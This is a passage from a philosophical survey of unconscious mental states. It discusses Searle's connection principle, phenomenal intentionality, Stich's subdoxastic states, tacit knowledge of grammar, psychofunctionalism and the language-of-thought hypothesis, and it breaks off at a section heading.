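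The principle threatens theories of unconscious rules only if it says that the particular state in a speaker's brain could itself have been conscious, given the laws of nature. Even then, the conflict isn't straightforward. Fodor and Lepore imagine a pill that makes all the processes of learning and using a language open to introspection. Linguists would no longer be needed to discover the rules, because anyone could take the pill or ask someone who had, but their theories about unconscious rules might still be true.

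Fodor and Lepore argue that the version about individual states isn't plausible either. A state is a belief, a doubt or a desire at least partly because of what it can cause. Making a state conscious changes what it can cause, and Searle agrees that consciousness makes a difference to behaviour. The change might be so great that the result would be a different state, not the old one made conscious.

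Fodor and Lepore's example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in this situation can't produce the word, but they guess its first letter and number of syllables better than chance. On one standard explanation, each word a person knows has a mental representation with a level of excitation, and she becomes conscious of the word when that level crosses a threshold. Just below the threshold, the representation helps her guess the first letter, and above it she can say the word. Fodor and Lepore suggest that these two states may differ so much in their effects that the first could never have been the second, just as some whispers could not have been shouts even though they had the same content. They don't insist on this example, since the principle as they have formulated it is false if even one contentful state is essentially unconscious.

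They admit this is a technical objection. Searle answered them in *The connection principle and the ontology of the unconscious* (1994), and he had already described unconscious states in a way that seems to avoid the problem. In the sixth step of his original argument, he says the unconscious consists of features of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts. Since a cause doesn't have to be able to turn into its effect, the state just below the threshold can lead to conscious remembering even if no single state could have been both.

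But this version needs a restriction on how the brain state may cause the conscious thought, because the imaginary pill would also enable the rule behind "singer" to cause conscious thoughts about itself. Kriegel suggests counting only what is possible under the laws of psychology. The sleeping girl's belief could then be conscious, since it only happens to be unconscious at the moment, whereas the rule presumably could not. But this restriction might also exclude some of Freud's unconscious wishes. Fodor and Lepore note that, on Freudian theories, certain states may have to be unconscious to have their effects. If so, those states could not become conscious under the laws of psychology, and Searle would have to deny them content as well.

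### Ludwig's dilemma

Ludwig accepts the connection principle but doesn't think Searle's argument supports it. His objection concerns the claim that the neurophysiology of an unconscious state is not enough to give it an aspectual shape. "Not enough" could mean either that a description of the neurons doesn't logically entail the aspectual shape or that the neurons don't causally produce it.

On the first reading, no description of the sleeping girl's neurons entails that she has a belief about the evening star. But her neurons might still produce that belief as a matter of natural law, in which case the belief would not depend on consciousness.

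Suppose instead that the neurons don't produce the aspectual shape. If this is because neurons never produce aspectual shapes, conscious thoughts can't get theirs from the brain either. Searle can't accept that, because he holds that the facts about the brain are always causally sufficient for the facts about the mind. If only the neurons involved in unconscious states can't produce them, Searle is assuming what he set out to prove, since his opponents believe that the brain states underlying deep unconscious rules can.

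Searle replied that specifying the neurons' features does not specify an aspectual shape. Ludwig grants this, but says that it again concerns only what one description entails about another. The same is true of conscious thoughts, which Searle nevertheless believes the brain produces. This answer seems decisive, because Searle needs a difference between conscious and unconscious brain states that explains why only the conscious ones can produce an aspectual shape by themselves, and his argument doesn't contain one.

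Ludwig would ask instead what makes an unconscious state one person's and not another's. In later work he argued that such a state belongs to a person only if it tends to produce a conscious state in that person. This argument is more promising for beliefs and wishes than for rules of pronunciation. A theorist who attributes a rule to the speaker's language system can say whose rule it is by saying whose brain contains the system, without claiming that the rule is the speaker's own attitude.

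### Consciousness as the source of content

Searle's view is an early version of what philosophers now call phenomenal intentionality theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), supporters of the theory hold that some experiences are about things simply because of what it is like to have them. Someone who has the experience of seeing a red cube thereby represents a red cube, even if she is hallucinating. On the strong version, all intentionality is of this kind. On the more popular moderate version, some states that are not experiences are also about things, but they owe their content at least partly to experiences.

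Many supporters argue that only consciousness can make content determinate. In the best-known example, from W. V. Quine, whenever a rabbit crosses a woman's lawn, so do all its undetached parts, and whatever causes her to think "rabbit" involves both. The argument goes that a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth still couldn't tell which of the two she was thinking about. Saul Kripke made a similar point about arithmetic with an operation called "quus", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 but gives 5 if either number is 57 or more. Supporters hold that nothing in a man's brain, surroundings or finite dispositions determines that he means plus rather than quus. Yet it seems obvious that he means plus and that she is thinking about rabbits.

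In *Consciousness and Intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) use a similar argument against theories on which a thought gets its content from the inferences it takes part in. A thinker might have mental names for Ann and Bob and a mental predicate that applies to Ann but not to Bob. We can reinterpret her symbols so that each name stands for the other person and Ann and Bob are exchanged in what every predicate applies to. The sentence that combines this predicate with the name "Ann" is still true, because the predicate now applies to Bob and "Ann" now stands for him. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value. If we make this exchange in only one possible world, each sentence is true in the same worlds as before, so the same sentences follow from one another. The thinker's inferences therefore fit both interpretations, although her symbols mean different things under each.

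Supporters of the theory say that consciousness determines whether a thought is about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, because the two thoughts feel different. This requires thoughts to have a phenomenal character of their own, beyond that of the images and inner speech that accompany them. Terence Horgan and John Tienson give the example of "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. They say the words sound the same in the mind, but the experience changes with the meaning. Critics reply that the images change too. Robert Wilson reports thinking twice that George Bush was president, first with sounds and pictures from a speech and later with nothing distinctive.

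When Mendelovici and Bourget themselves think about birds, they find something in consciousness that they describe as "gisty", but not the full idea of a bird. This seems a sensible description of much ordinary thinking, but it makes the argument from determinate content harder to use, because a gist may not distinguish rabbits from their undetached parts.

Kriegel raises a difficulty that resembles Ludwig's. Something must make a conscious thought about rabbits be about rabbits and not their parts. If it is a subtle natural relation between the thinker's neurons and rabbits, an unconscious belief could presumably have the same relation to them. If it is not natural, anyone who accepts the argument has to give up trying to explain content naturalistically. Kriegel thinks Searle might not mind doing so but most philosophers would. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry makes the related point that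 if the physical facts don't determine content but consciousness does, then consciousness is something over and above the physical facts.

### What becomes of the unconscious rule

Supporters of phenomenal intentionality theory disagree about unconscious states, including how to treat the rule behind "singer." Mendelovici and Bourget prefer to say that it has no content. They define intentionality by pointing to thoughts and visual experiences that people can introspect, and they count other states as intentional only if they are the same kind of thing. On their view, the state behind "singer" may register whether a word comes from a verb, and it does affect how the speaker says the word. Linguists can call this representation if they find it useful, since Mendelovici and Bourget deny only that it is the same thing as the aboutness of a conscious thought.

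They consider this position conciliatory, and it is about the rule, since a linguist could accept it without changing her theory. But they treat stored beliefs in the same way. On their view, a sleeping man who believes that Paris is the capital of France has only a tendency to think so when the subject comes up, and this tendency has no intentional content. They recognize that stored beliefs would count as intentional if their definition started from such beliefs. This could be a reason to start there, since beliefs are among the most familiar examples of states that are about something.

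Searle does grant that the sleeping man's belief has content while he sleeps, because it could become conscious, whereas the rule has none. Coleman (2022), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, objects that a tendency to produce something is not an instance of that thing. An unlit bomb is not in any sense exploding just because it would explode if somebody lit the fuse. Likewise, a state that would produce a thought about Paris need not be about Paris yet. Schröder similarly objects that potential consciousness doesn't preserve an aspectual shape the way actual consciousness does.

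The bomb example is a good objection to the claim that a tendency has content only because of what it would produce. It does not affect a theory on which the stored belief has content for some other reason, such as its present effects on the man's behaviour. Christopher Peacocke has argued that behaviour matters too. If we looked only at what someone like the biased manager would consciously think, we would miss any sexist beliefs that her actions reveal.

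A further possibility is that unconscious states get their content from interpretation. Kriegel develops this idea in discussing Colin McGinn, who suggested that only conscious states have content of their own. Suppose a woman says she is flying to the capital of Georgia and boards a plane to Atlanta. We ascribe to her the unconscious belief that Atlanta is the capital because this makes sense of what she does. On this view, her state is a belief about Atlanta only because we interpret it that way. But our interpretation must also be about something. If it is unconscious too, it needs another interpretation, and so on until someone interprets consciously. In later work Kriegel appealed to an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows every other fact about the world, so that a state could have content even if nobody had interpreted it.

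An ideal interpreter could well ascribe the rule to the speaker. She would know how the speaker pronounces "blinger", and could check whether the speaker's brain contains something that responds to verbs or only a list of words. The rule would then have content, but only because of how she would describe the speaker. She would base that description on an explanation of how the speaker's brain works, and it is hard to see what the content would add to that explanation. Searle wanted unconscious beliefs to be genuinely about things because they explain what people do.

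David Bourget, in other work, and David Pitt, both supporters of the theory, suggest that some states we call unconscious are really experiences that we are unaware of, just as we are unaware of our neighbours' experiences. Mendelovici and Bourget think this may be true of a few states, such as those that let people with blindsight respond to things they say they cannot see. They doubt that it is true of unconscious states in general, because cognitive scientists posit so many of them, with a wide range of contents that nobody can introspect. It seems particularly unlikely, for example, that we have a hidden experience of deriving "singer" from "sing".

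### Coleman's unconscious qualities

Coleman's own proposal is easy to confuse with Bourget and Pitt's. He thinks that unconscious states may have the same qualities as experiences without being experienced by anyone. He compares these qualities to the colours of a sunset, which some philosophers believe remain when nobody is looking. On his view, being conscious of a pain or a feeling of anger reveals a quality that could have been there without our being conscious of it.

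Coleman combines three claims. Franz Brentano held that everything mental is about something, phenomenal intentionality theorists hold that this aboutness depends on the qualities of experience, and Freud held that much of the mind is unconscious. If all three are right, Coleman argues, the qualities that carry content must be able to exist unconsciously. He thinks this also explains how conscious and unconscious thoughts can work together. If anger has the same quality whether or not a man is conscious of it, it can shape his actions in both cases. It is less clear how unconscious anger could take part in the same chains of reasoning as conscious thoughts if it had no qualities and therefore no content.

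Coleman spends most of his paper answering arguments that such qualities are impossible. Searle had objected that they would commit us to dualism, because an unconscious brain contains nothing except neurophysiology. Coleman answers that Searle takes conscious qualities to be features of the brain, and gives no reason why unconscious ones couldn't be too. Charles Siewert argues that experiences of yellow and blue differ in how things look to someone, and that no unconscious states could differ in this way. Coleman agrees that nothing looks blue to a person who isn't conscious of it. But he thinks that something's looking blue to her may consist of a colour quality and her awareness of it, and that the quality could exist without the awareness.

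These replies show that some familiar arguments beg the question, but they don't show that unconscious qualities exist. Coleman's positive case depends on the claim that qualities carry content. Someone who thinks an unconscious wish gets its content in another way can explain how it interacts with conscious thoughts without attributing any qualities to it.

The pronunciation rule is also a harder case for Coleman than anger. He allows that we might recognize a mental quality by its functional role, so that an unconscious state has the quality of anger if it does what felt anger does. But no familiar experience does what the rule does. A linguist's conscious knowledge of the rule has different effects, since she uses it to explain the rule to her students but not to pronounce "singer". Coleman could still suppose that the rule has some quality nobody has ever been conscious of, but the evidence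 from "blinger" gives him no reason to.

### Content from tracking or biological function

Naturalists about content deny that unconscious states must borrow their content from consciousness. Some, including Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, hold that a state is about what it tracks, roughly as footprints in the snow carry information about a thief. Others, the teleosemanticists, follow Ruth Millikan in appealing to biological function. Gillett (1996), in *Searle and the "Deep Unconscious"*, uses Millikan's theory to answer Searle, arguing that it defines intentionality without mentioning consciousness. On such an account, the speaker's brain could represent that "singer" comes from a verb if it contained a state whose function was to register this.

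Searle would say that tracking and function still leave out aspectual shape. Block suggests that cognitive scientists should answer him by appealing to a language of thought, meaning sentence-like symbols in the brain. The sleeping girl might have one symbol for the evening star and another for the morning star. Both would refer to Venus, but only the first would occur in her stored belief that it is beautiful, so the belief would have an aspectual shape while she slept. This answer requires a particular representational format and some account of how the symbols refer, but it doesn't require the symbols to be conscious. Searle therefore overlooks at least one serious candidate in his fifth step.

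Mendelovici and Bourget object that tracking theories get the content of experience wrong. When someone sees a ripe tomato, her visual system tracks something like a disposition to reflect light with wavelengths around 650 nanometres. The redness she sees is vivid and warm, but a disposition to reflect light seems to be neither. One can reply that the redness and the disposition are the same property represented in two ways, but they consider that an excuse unless there is independent evidence for it. Even if they are right, the objection applies only to conscious experience. They agree that unconscious states track things, and that tracking can make these states useful in explanations.

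Martin Davies has suggested that Searle may be right about one kind of intentionality, while cognitive scientists use other kinds that don't depend on consciousness. Kriegel's example of a fish that flees from a whale shows why a state could have one of these other kinds without having Searle's. We can't tell from the fish's behaviour whether its brain state is about a whale or about undetached whale parts, and perhaps there is no fact of the matter. But the state still carries information that explains why the fish swims away.

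The rule behind "singer" seems to need more than this, since a linguist wants to know whether the speaker is using a rule about verbs or a list of words. But the way the speaker pronounces "blinger" helps to decide between those, and other invented words can provide further evidence. The linguist doesn't also have to decide between verbs and undetached verb parts, and her explanation is no worse if the rule's content is indeterminate at that level.

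## States that inform beliefs without being beliefs

Even if a linguist finds good evidence that a speaker's brain represents the rule behind "singer", it doesn't follow that the speaker believes the rule. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, holds that such states have content but differ from beliefs in ways psychologists should not ignore. McDowell and Searle would deny that they have content. Subdoxastic states and beliefs differ mainly in functional role, meaning what they can contribute to a person's reasoning. Consciousness also matters, because people can usually become aware of what they believe.

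Stich approaches the distinction through an old problem about knowledge. People infer many of their beliefs from other beliefs, but they can't infer all of them that way without going in a circle or back forever. When a walker sees a pig a few metres away, she seems to come to believe it is there without inferring it from other beliefs. Something in her visual system must have led her to that belief, but we wouldn't ordinarily call it a belief too.

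### Grammar, random dots and enlarged pupils

The first of Stich's three examples is a man who has never studied grammar. An experimenter teaches him the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" by giving him a few sentences of each kind, and he then classifies new sentences very consistently. He believes that a particular sentence is grammatical but can't say how he came to think so. Presumably, states that store information about the grammar of his language helped produce the belief. Stich suspects they don't store it as a set of rules, but assumes for the sake of the example that they do.

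The second example comes from experiments by Béla Julesz. He filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with a random pattern of black and white dots and showed viewers two copies, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, the viewers saw no depth. When he moved a section of one copy sideways, they clearly saw that section in front of the rest or behind it, depending on whether he had moved it towards the nose or towards the ear. Because the dots were random, neither copy contained depth cues such as perspective or familiar shapes, so the visual system could detect depth only from the disparity between the copies. The viewers could report that some dots looked nearer than others, but they could not report the disparity or explain why the dots looked that way.

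In the third example, E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but they couldn't say why and generally couldn't point to any difference between the two.

These experiments show that something in the viewers responds to disparity and pupil size, but they don't by themselves show that it responds through a state with content. The case for content seems stronger with disparity, because the visual system has to match the dots in the two copies before it can measure the disparity between them. Large pupils might trigger liking more directly.

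### Access and integration

Stich thinks two features separate beliefs from the states in these examples. One is access to consciousness. An adult who believes the bank is shut will generally say so if someone asks, unless he has a reason to mislead them, and he can also say that he believes it. (Toddlers can often say what they believe but not that they believe it.) Even if the adult is temporarily paralysed or would rather keep quiet, the question will usually make him aware of the answer. Speakers have no such access to their stored grammar. Stich points out that linguists would find it much easier to write grammars if speakers did.

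The other feature is inferential integration. A subdoxastic state can lead to some of a person's beliefs, but only to a narrow range of them. Suppose that a speaker's language system stores a rule, r, and that she has read, and believes, that Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken if r holds. If her stored rule were an ordinary belief, she would have both premises and would probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Instead, she can use r in every conversation she has and still wonder whether Chomsky is right. If a friend then tells her that r holds, she can draw the conclusion at once. She draws it from her new belief and not from the stored rule, so she could do the same even if the friend were wrong and her language system used some other rule.

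Beliefs don't seem to affect subdoxastic states either. One of Julesz's viewers might learn from an instrument that a certain dot falls slightly nearer the nose in his left eye than in his right. He could combine this belief with almost any of his others, but his visual system would still measure the disparity from the images alone.

### Harman's case for calling them beliefs

Gilbert Harman's argument in *Thought* (1973) would abolish the distinction between beliefs and the states that inform them. As Stich reports it, Harman notes that people judge distance by cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture. He finds it natural to call this inference, since we also talk of computers inferring things. The inference can't start from how things look, because the cues help to determine how they look, so Harman traces it back to the stimulation of the retina. The perceiver uses these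 stimulations as people use beliefs in inference, and Harman takes this as some reason to say that the perceiver believes them.

Stich agrees with Harman that perception may well involve inference all the way down to the retina. He thinks psychologists have to settle this by finding out how similar perception is to ordinary reasoning, not by asking whether the word "inference" sounds natural. But he rejects Harman's other assumption, that only beliefs can take part in inference. If perception involves inference at such an early stage, that would show that states other than beliefs can take part in it.

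Stich argues that this disagreement is about more than words, because if we called the stored rule a belief, we would still need a new word for the states that people can report and combine with the rest of what they believe.

Stich also asks what, on Harman's view, a perceiver believes when something stimulates his retina. The perceiver can hardly believe that his retina is being stimulated in a certain way, because most people know nothing about such things. Harman answers that the stimulations are non-linguistic representations and that we may never be able to put their content into words. Stich thinks Harman needs this mysterious content only because he calls the stimulations beliefs. If we don't call them beliefs, we can say that a state represents a certain dot as displaced, even though the viewer has no such belief. This seems the better answer, since an experimenter can state that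 content exactly by measuring the two patterns.

Harman and Stich both allow that inference may occur below the level of belief. Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, deny that it occurs in systems such as vision. In their view, a thinker who infers something must take her premises to support her conclusion, which is how inferring differs from associating one thought with another. Psychologists often explain perceived size by unconscious inference. A friend who walks away fills a smaller angle at the eye but doesn't seem to shrink, and they propose that this is because the visual system multiplies the angle by the apparent distance. It could presumably do this without taking the angle and distance to support a conclusion about size. If it did take them to support one, Ludwig and Munroe argue, it would be a homunculus, an agent inside the person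 whose own abilities need explaining. Any explanation of those abilities that didn't require another agent could have explained the person's abilities in the first place.

If Ludwig and Munroe are right, Harman's argument fails at an earlier step than Stich thought. Stich's distinction would survive, because it requires only that some states carry information towards beliefs, whether or not the process counts as inference. Ludwig and Munroe also doubt that much of the ordinary notion of representation remains once we define what vision scientists mean by the word. Stich has already given up part of that notion. For him, a state represents that p if it resembles the belief that p in some interesting way, such as in its usual causes or its effects. How much resemblance is enough depends on the purposes of the research.

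### Where the criteria come apart

The photographs are a difficult case for the criterion of access, since some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. In that respect, the state that registers pupil size is like an ordinary belief that the person isn't thinking about. Stich compares it with a woman's belief about her mother's maiden name. Asking her for the name brings to mind what she already believed, but Stich thinks a question about the pupils would make the man form a new belief.

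His reason is that the state is isolated. Suppose one of the men has noticed that the earlobes are also larger in one photograph. If he believed that the pupils were larger too, he could infer that several features were larger, but he is unlikely to do so until he consciously notices the pupils. This interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on what we would expect the man to do, not on anything Hess observed. An experimenter could test it by taking the photographs away before asking about the pupils. If the men had to look again to answer, the question had probably led them to form the belief.

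Repressed beliefs raise the opposite problem, because they can affect a person's reasoning without becoming conscious. Stich says that people would have access to such beliefs if no psychological mechanism blocked it. Skidelsky (2007), in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, reports Martin Davies's objection that paradigm subdoxastic states might then count as beliefs too, because a hidden mechanism might also be blocking access to them. Stich had anticipated this possibility and thought that evidence of such a mechanism might persuade us to call them beliefs.

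Integration helps to separate repressed beliefs from subdoxastic states. If a man has repressed his belief that his father disliked him, the belief may still combine with the news that his father left a will and lead him to expect nothing from it. The stored rule doesn't combine with news in this way. A supposedly repressed belief that had only one fixed effect would be much harder to distinguish from a subdoxastic state.

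We also can't distinguish beliefs by counting inferences. A language system might perform an enormous number of inferences to analyse sentences, but its states would still be subdoxastic if they had little effect on reasoning about anything else. Mark Richard, whose objections Skidelsky also discusses, doubts that even such a limited range of inferences shows that a state is not a belief. Someone might believe that there will be trouble if Twain is asleep and that Clemens is asleep. If she doesn't know that Twain is Clemens, she won't infer that there will be trouble, although both states are beliefs. Likewise, perhaps the language system's stored rule fails to combine with beliefs only because it represents things differently.

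But the cases differ in what happens when the person learns more. Once she learns that Twain is Clemens, her old belief that Clemens is asleep lets her conclude that there will be trouble. If a speaker learns that her language system uses r, she gains a new belief about r. Any conclusion about Chomsky depends on that new belief, and the stored rule remains as isolated as before.

### Belief and the norms of reasoning

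Declan Smithies proposes a different boundary in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a blog post about his 2019 book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* that shares its title with Stich's paper. He starts from the fact that a woman whose language system stores r can believe that r doesn't hold without being irrational. She would be irrational if she believed both that r holds and that it doesn't. Unlike subdoxastic states, beliefs are subject to norms of coherence and justification.

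Smithies explains this in terms of phenomenal consciousness. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to judge it consciously when one considers whether it is true. The judgment that expresses a belief is an experience, though the belief itself is not. A stored rule doesn't give the speaker any such disposition. If she studies linguistics and judges that r holds, her judgment matches the stored rule but does not express it.

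Smithies gives consciousness a smaller role than Searle's connection principle does. He allows that a creature without consciousness could have mental representations, though not beliefs. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Smithies argues that only conceptual representation, the kind that can justify beliefs, depends on consciousness.

Smithies compares his criterion with Stich's by imagining two people who both believe that Chomsky is mistaken if r holds. The first would judge that r holds if she considered the question, but she isn't disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies thinks this is irrational because her state already commits her to that conclusion, so he counts the state as a belief even though it is isolated. The second is disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken but not to judge that r holds. Smithies thinks she is irrational too, because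 she ought not to draw a conclusion from a premise she isn't prepared to accept. He infers that her state is not a belief even though it is integrated.

The first case is fairly convincing, but the second could support either side. The error in the second person's thinking might be that she fails to judge something she believes. The case of the man who expects nothing from his father's will is much like hers. Smithies requires a disposition to judge only "under the right conditions", so he could say that repression prevents the man from making the judgment. He would then need to say which obstacles count, as Stich does.

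Smithies also argues that unconscious states can justify beliefs about the world only if they justify beliefs about themselves. Otherwise, someone might be justified in believing "r holds, and I don't have justification to believe that r holds", and he thinks nobody could be justified in believing this. Even if Smithies is right about justification, Stich could reply that a state might be a belief without giving us good reasons for belief.

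### Tacit knowledge and degrees of belief

Linguists and philosophers often say that speakers have tacit knowledge of their grammar. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, Ruth knows that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois and will say so if asked, but she can't state the semantic theory of her language. Gareth Evans argued in 1981 that tacit knowledge is a different kind of state from belief.

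Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains the argument with the example of a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat ill. The rat's supposed belief that the food is poisonous only leads it to avoid the food. A person with that belief could keep her family away from the food, eat tiny amounts to build up resistance or give it to an enemy, depending on what else she believed and wanted. Evans thought tacit knowledge of a linguistic rule was as inflexible as the rat's state, because it affects only how people speak and understand. In a passage that appears in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), he calls it "inferentially insulated" from the rest of a person's thoughts.

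Evans thought that researchers could discover what a speaker tacitly knows. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Another might have a state for each of the 20 words, so that two states together explain how she understands any sentence. Both can understand all 100. But if the second speaker hears a new word in a few sentences, she can understand others that contain it. If an injury destroys her grasp of one word, she will lose all ten sentences that contain it.

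Davies showed that patterns of loss can mislead. He imagined a speaker who has learned the sentences as a list, which her brain stores in a grid of cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. A shortage could make her lose all the sentences with a certain name, just as if she had stopped understanding that name. Davies therefore also wanted to know how speakers revise what they know, since the system should be sensitive to the information it stores. Wright raised a more general doubt by asking why we could not just list the meanings of the 100 sentences and add that one physical state helps to explain how a speaker understands all the sentences with a certain name. That would describe the same causes without supposing that the speaker tacitly knows what the name refers to.

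Davies hoped to use concepts to distinguish beliefs from the states that merely inform them. Someone who can think that the dog is wet and that the cat is asleep can also think that the dog is asleep, but a subsystem might register the first two without being able to register the third. In *Knowledge of Grammar and Concept Possession*, Barrios uses concepts to argue that speakers don't believe the principles of their grammar. English speakers accept "John likes himself" and reject "John's mother likes himself". Linguists explain this with a principle involving c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree diagram. Children with Williams syndrome, who typically score between 50 and 70 on IQ tests, judge sentences of this kind accurately, although it is hard to believe that they have the concept of c-command. James Higginbotham held that ordinary speakers do have the concept,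 even though they have no conscious view of it. Barrios replies that someone has a concept only if she can use its content in several areas of thought. A speaker who had the concept of c-command could presumably recognize the same relation in a family tree.

Even this test doesn't give a sharp boundary, because a person might be able to use a content in many areas of thought or in only two. Skidelsky accepts the intuitive distinction but argues that access, integration and concepts all fail to give it a principled basis. Wright also imagines a rat that moves the poison to an aggressor's feeding place and keeps her young away from it, and says we might then begin to explain her behaviour by her beliefs. It would be arbitrary to pick one of these abilities as the point at which belief begins. Ordinary beliefs are not fully integrated either. A man may know that the library closes on Mondays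 and that today is Monday, and still set off to return his books. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues more generally that the states people express in words and those that show only in their other behaviour both meet such standards imperfectly.

The boundary therefore seems to be a matter of degree but can still be psychologically important. Stored grammar and the measure of disparity are so far from ordinary belief that we can classify them without drawing an exact line. The state that registers pupil size is closer to the boundary because the men might have become aware of what it represents.

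Stich suspects that there is a reason access and integration usually go together. Carruthers's idea of global broadcasting suggests one explanation. If a content were broadcast, the systems for speech and for general reasoning would both receive it, so the person could report it and draw conclusions from it. If only the visual system had the content, she could do neither.

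## The view that representation and functional role run through all of cognition

A state of the visual system has causes and effects, and may have content, even if nobody can report it and it combines with few of a person's beliefs. Many cognitive scientists therefore treat avowal as only one possible effect of a psychological state, and expect theories of functional role and representation to cover states that never lead to it. Their argument doesn't depend on any view about which states are phenomenally conscious.

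### Letting science find the functional roles

Functionalists disagree about how to identify a mental state's functional role. Analytic functionalists, such as David Lewis, start from everyday truisms, for example that injuries cause pain and that people in pain want it to stop. Psychofunctionalists, as Block named them in 1978, start from the best scientific psychology, which may include causes and effects that ordinary speakers have never heard of.

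Both can write their definitions in the same way. Let T be a long statement of how n kinds of internal state interact with stimuli, behaviour and one another. If we replace the name of each kind with a variable, we can say:

*A person is in a state of the first kind if and only if there are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) is true of her and she is in x₁.*

The definition uses no mental words, because it identifies each kind by its place in the whole pattern of causes and effects. If T comes from vision science, it has a variable for the measure of disparity, which it would lack if it came from everyday psychology, and the definition of that state has the same form as the definition of belief. Avowal then appears in T as an effect of certain states under certain conditions.

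Research on memory shows why someone might prefer the scientific version. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M., who could afterwards hold a conversation but formed almost no lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes from one day to the next, although he didn't remember doing the task before. Psychologists concluded that learning a skill and remembering an event depend on different systems. They could not have discovered this by asking H.M. what he remembered, because his sincere answers left out the skill he had learned.

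Block thought psychofunctionalism was too narrow. If human psychology defines belief, then a Martian who talks and acts like us but has different internal processes has no beliefs. A psychofunctionalist can avoid this by describing the roles more coarsely, so that humans and Martians share them. But a coarse enough description might also count the stored rule of grammar as a belief, since it too carries information and influences what people do. Psychofunctionalism implies that we can discover and define the roles of avowed and unavowed states in the same way, but whether the roles themselves are alike depends on the details of T.

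McDowell's point about reason-giving explanation is a serious objection to a psychofunctionalist account of belief, but it has little force against an account of the disparity measure.

### How a subsystem's state can be wrong

A functional role doesn't by itself settle what a state is about. On the simplest tracking theory, a state is about whatever reliably causes it, but it is then hard to see how the state could ever be wrong. Suppose a state of a woman's visual system usually occurs when one surface is nearer to her than the surface around it. It also occurs when she looks at one of Julesz's pairs of dot patterns, although both patterns are flat. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about "a nearer surface or a suitable pair of flat patterns", and it is correct in both cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

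Millikan's solution is to ask how other systems use the state, and what had to be true for that use to help the woman's ancestors survive. The systems that guide the hand use it to control how far she reaches. When her ancestors picked fruit with the help of such a state, they succeeded because the fruit was nearer than the leaves behind it. Pairs of printed patterns played no part in their success. The state therefore represents that one surface is nearer than another, and it misrepresents when she looks at Julesz's patterns. If she reached for the square that seems to float in front of the page, she would find nothing there.

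Nicholas Shea developed a related theory for subpersonal states in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). For a system to have a task, it must reliably bring about some outcome in a range of circumstances, and a process such as natural selection or learning must explain why it tends to do so. A state inside the system represents a condition if its relation to that condition, often a correlation, helps explain how the system performs the task. The woman's hand reaches the fruit from many starting positions partly because a state of her visual system correlates with the fruit's distance.

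This approach can assign different contents to different stages of the same process. An early state correlates with the disparity between the two images, and later stages use it to compute depth. The woman looking at Julesz's patterns could not have avowed either the early state or the later one. The early state is still correct, because the patterns do differ by that amount, while the later one is wrong because nothing is nearer.

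Shea and Millikan can agree with McDowell that the cells of the visual system understand nothing. On their theories, the woman's success in reaching for things helps to determine the content, but the content still belongs to a state of her visual system. A description of the chain of causes from her retina to her muscles wouldn't by itself tell us why her hand so often ends up where the fruit is, or why it misses in a predictable way when she sees Julesz's patterns, even if that chain explains every movement of her hand.

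A more difficult objection concerns the role of history in Millikan's theory. If lightning happened to assemble an exact duplicate of the woman, the duplicate would reach for fruit just as well, yet Millikan would have to say that its states had no content. Many philosophers find this implausible. But the objection applies as much to the duplicate's considered opinions as to its visual system, so it gives no reason to think that only avowed states have content.

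### Six marks of a language of thought

A state that represents depth could work like a dial, a picture or a sentence. Fodor proposed in 1975 that people think in an inner language that nobody speaks or hears, whose symbols combine somewhat as words do. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defend a new version of this language-of-thought hypothesis. They accept that minds also use images, maps and many other formats. But they look for the language of thought in vision, snap judgments and creatures that can't talk, where it seems least likely to be. They judge how language-like a format is by how many of six properties it has.

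A format has discrete constituents if it has separate parts for separate features. We can delete "pink" from "pink square" and still have "square". In a painting of a pink square, the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the shape.

Role-filler independence means that a symbol stays the same whatever role it plays, and that a role stays the same whatever fills it. "Ann" is the same word in "Ann pushed Bob" and "Bob pushed Ann", and the role of pusher is the same in both sentences. Maps lack this property, at least in part, because a symbol's position on the map is part of its content. Moving the symbol for a tree also changes what it represents.

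In a format with predicate–argument structure, a predicate can combine with an argument to form a whole that is true or false. "Ann is tall" is true or false, whereas "tall Ann" only picks someone out. Logical operators are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if". A thinker who has them can infer "they are in the kitchen" from "the keys are in the car or the kitchen" and "they are not in the car" by relying on the form of the premises, whatever they are about.

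Inferential promiscuity means that a thinker can use a representation in inferences automatically and without putting it into words. A commuter who sees her bus pulling away may conclude that she will be late before saying anything to herself. Inferential promiscuity is similar to Stich's inferential integration but weaker. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say in a note that a representation can be usable for inference even if the mind's organization restricts access to it.

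Abstract conceptual content leaves out sensory detail. A symbol can stand for bottles in general without representing any particular shape or colour, which a picture of a bottle could hardly do.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that the six properties could easily occur without one another, so if they keep occurring together in areas that psychologists have studied separately, a common format would explain it. They don't claim that a language of thought must have all six.

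### Seeing objects

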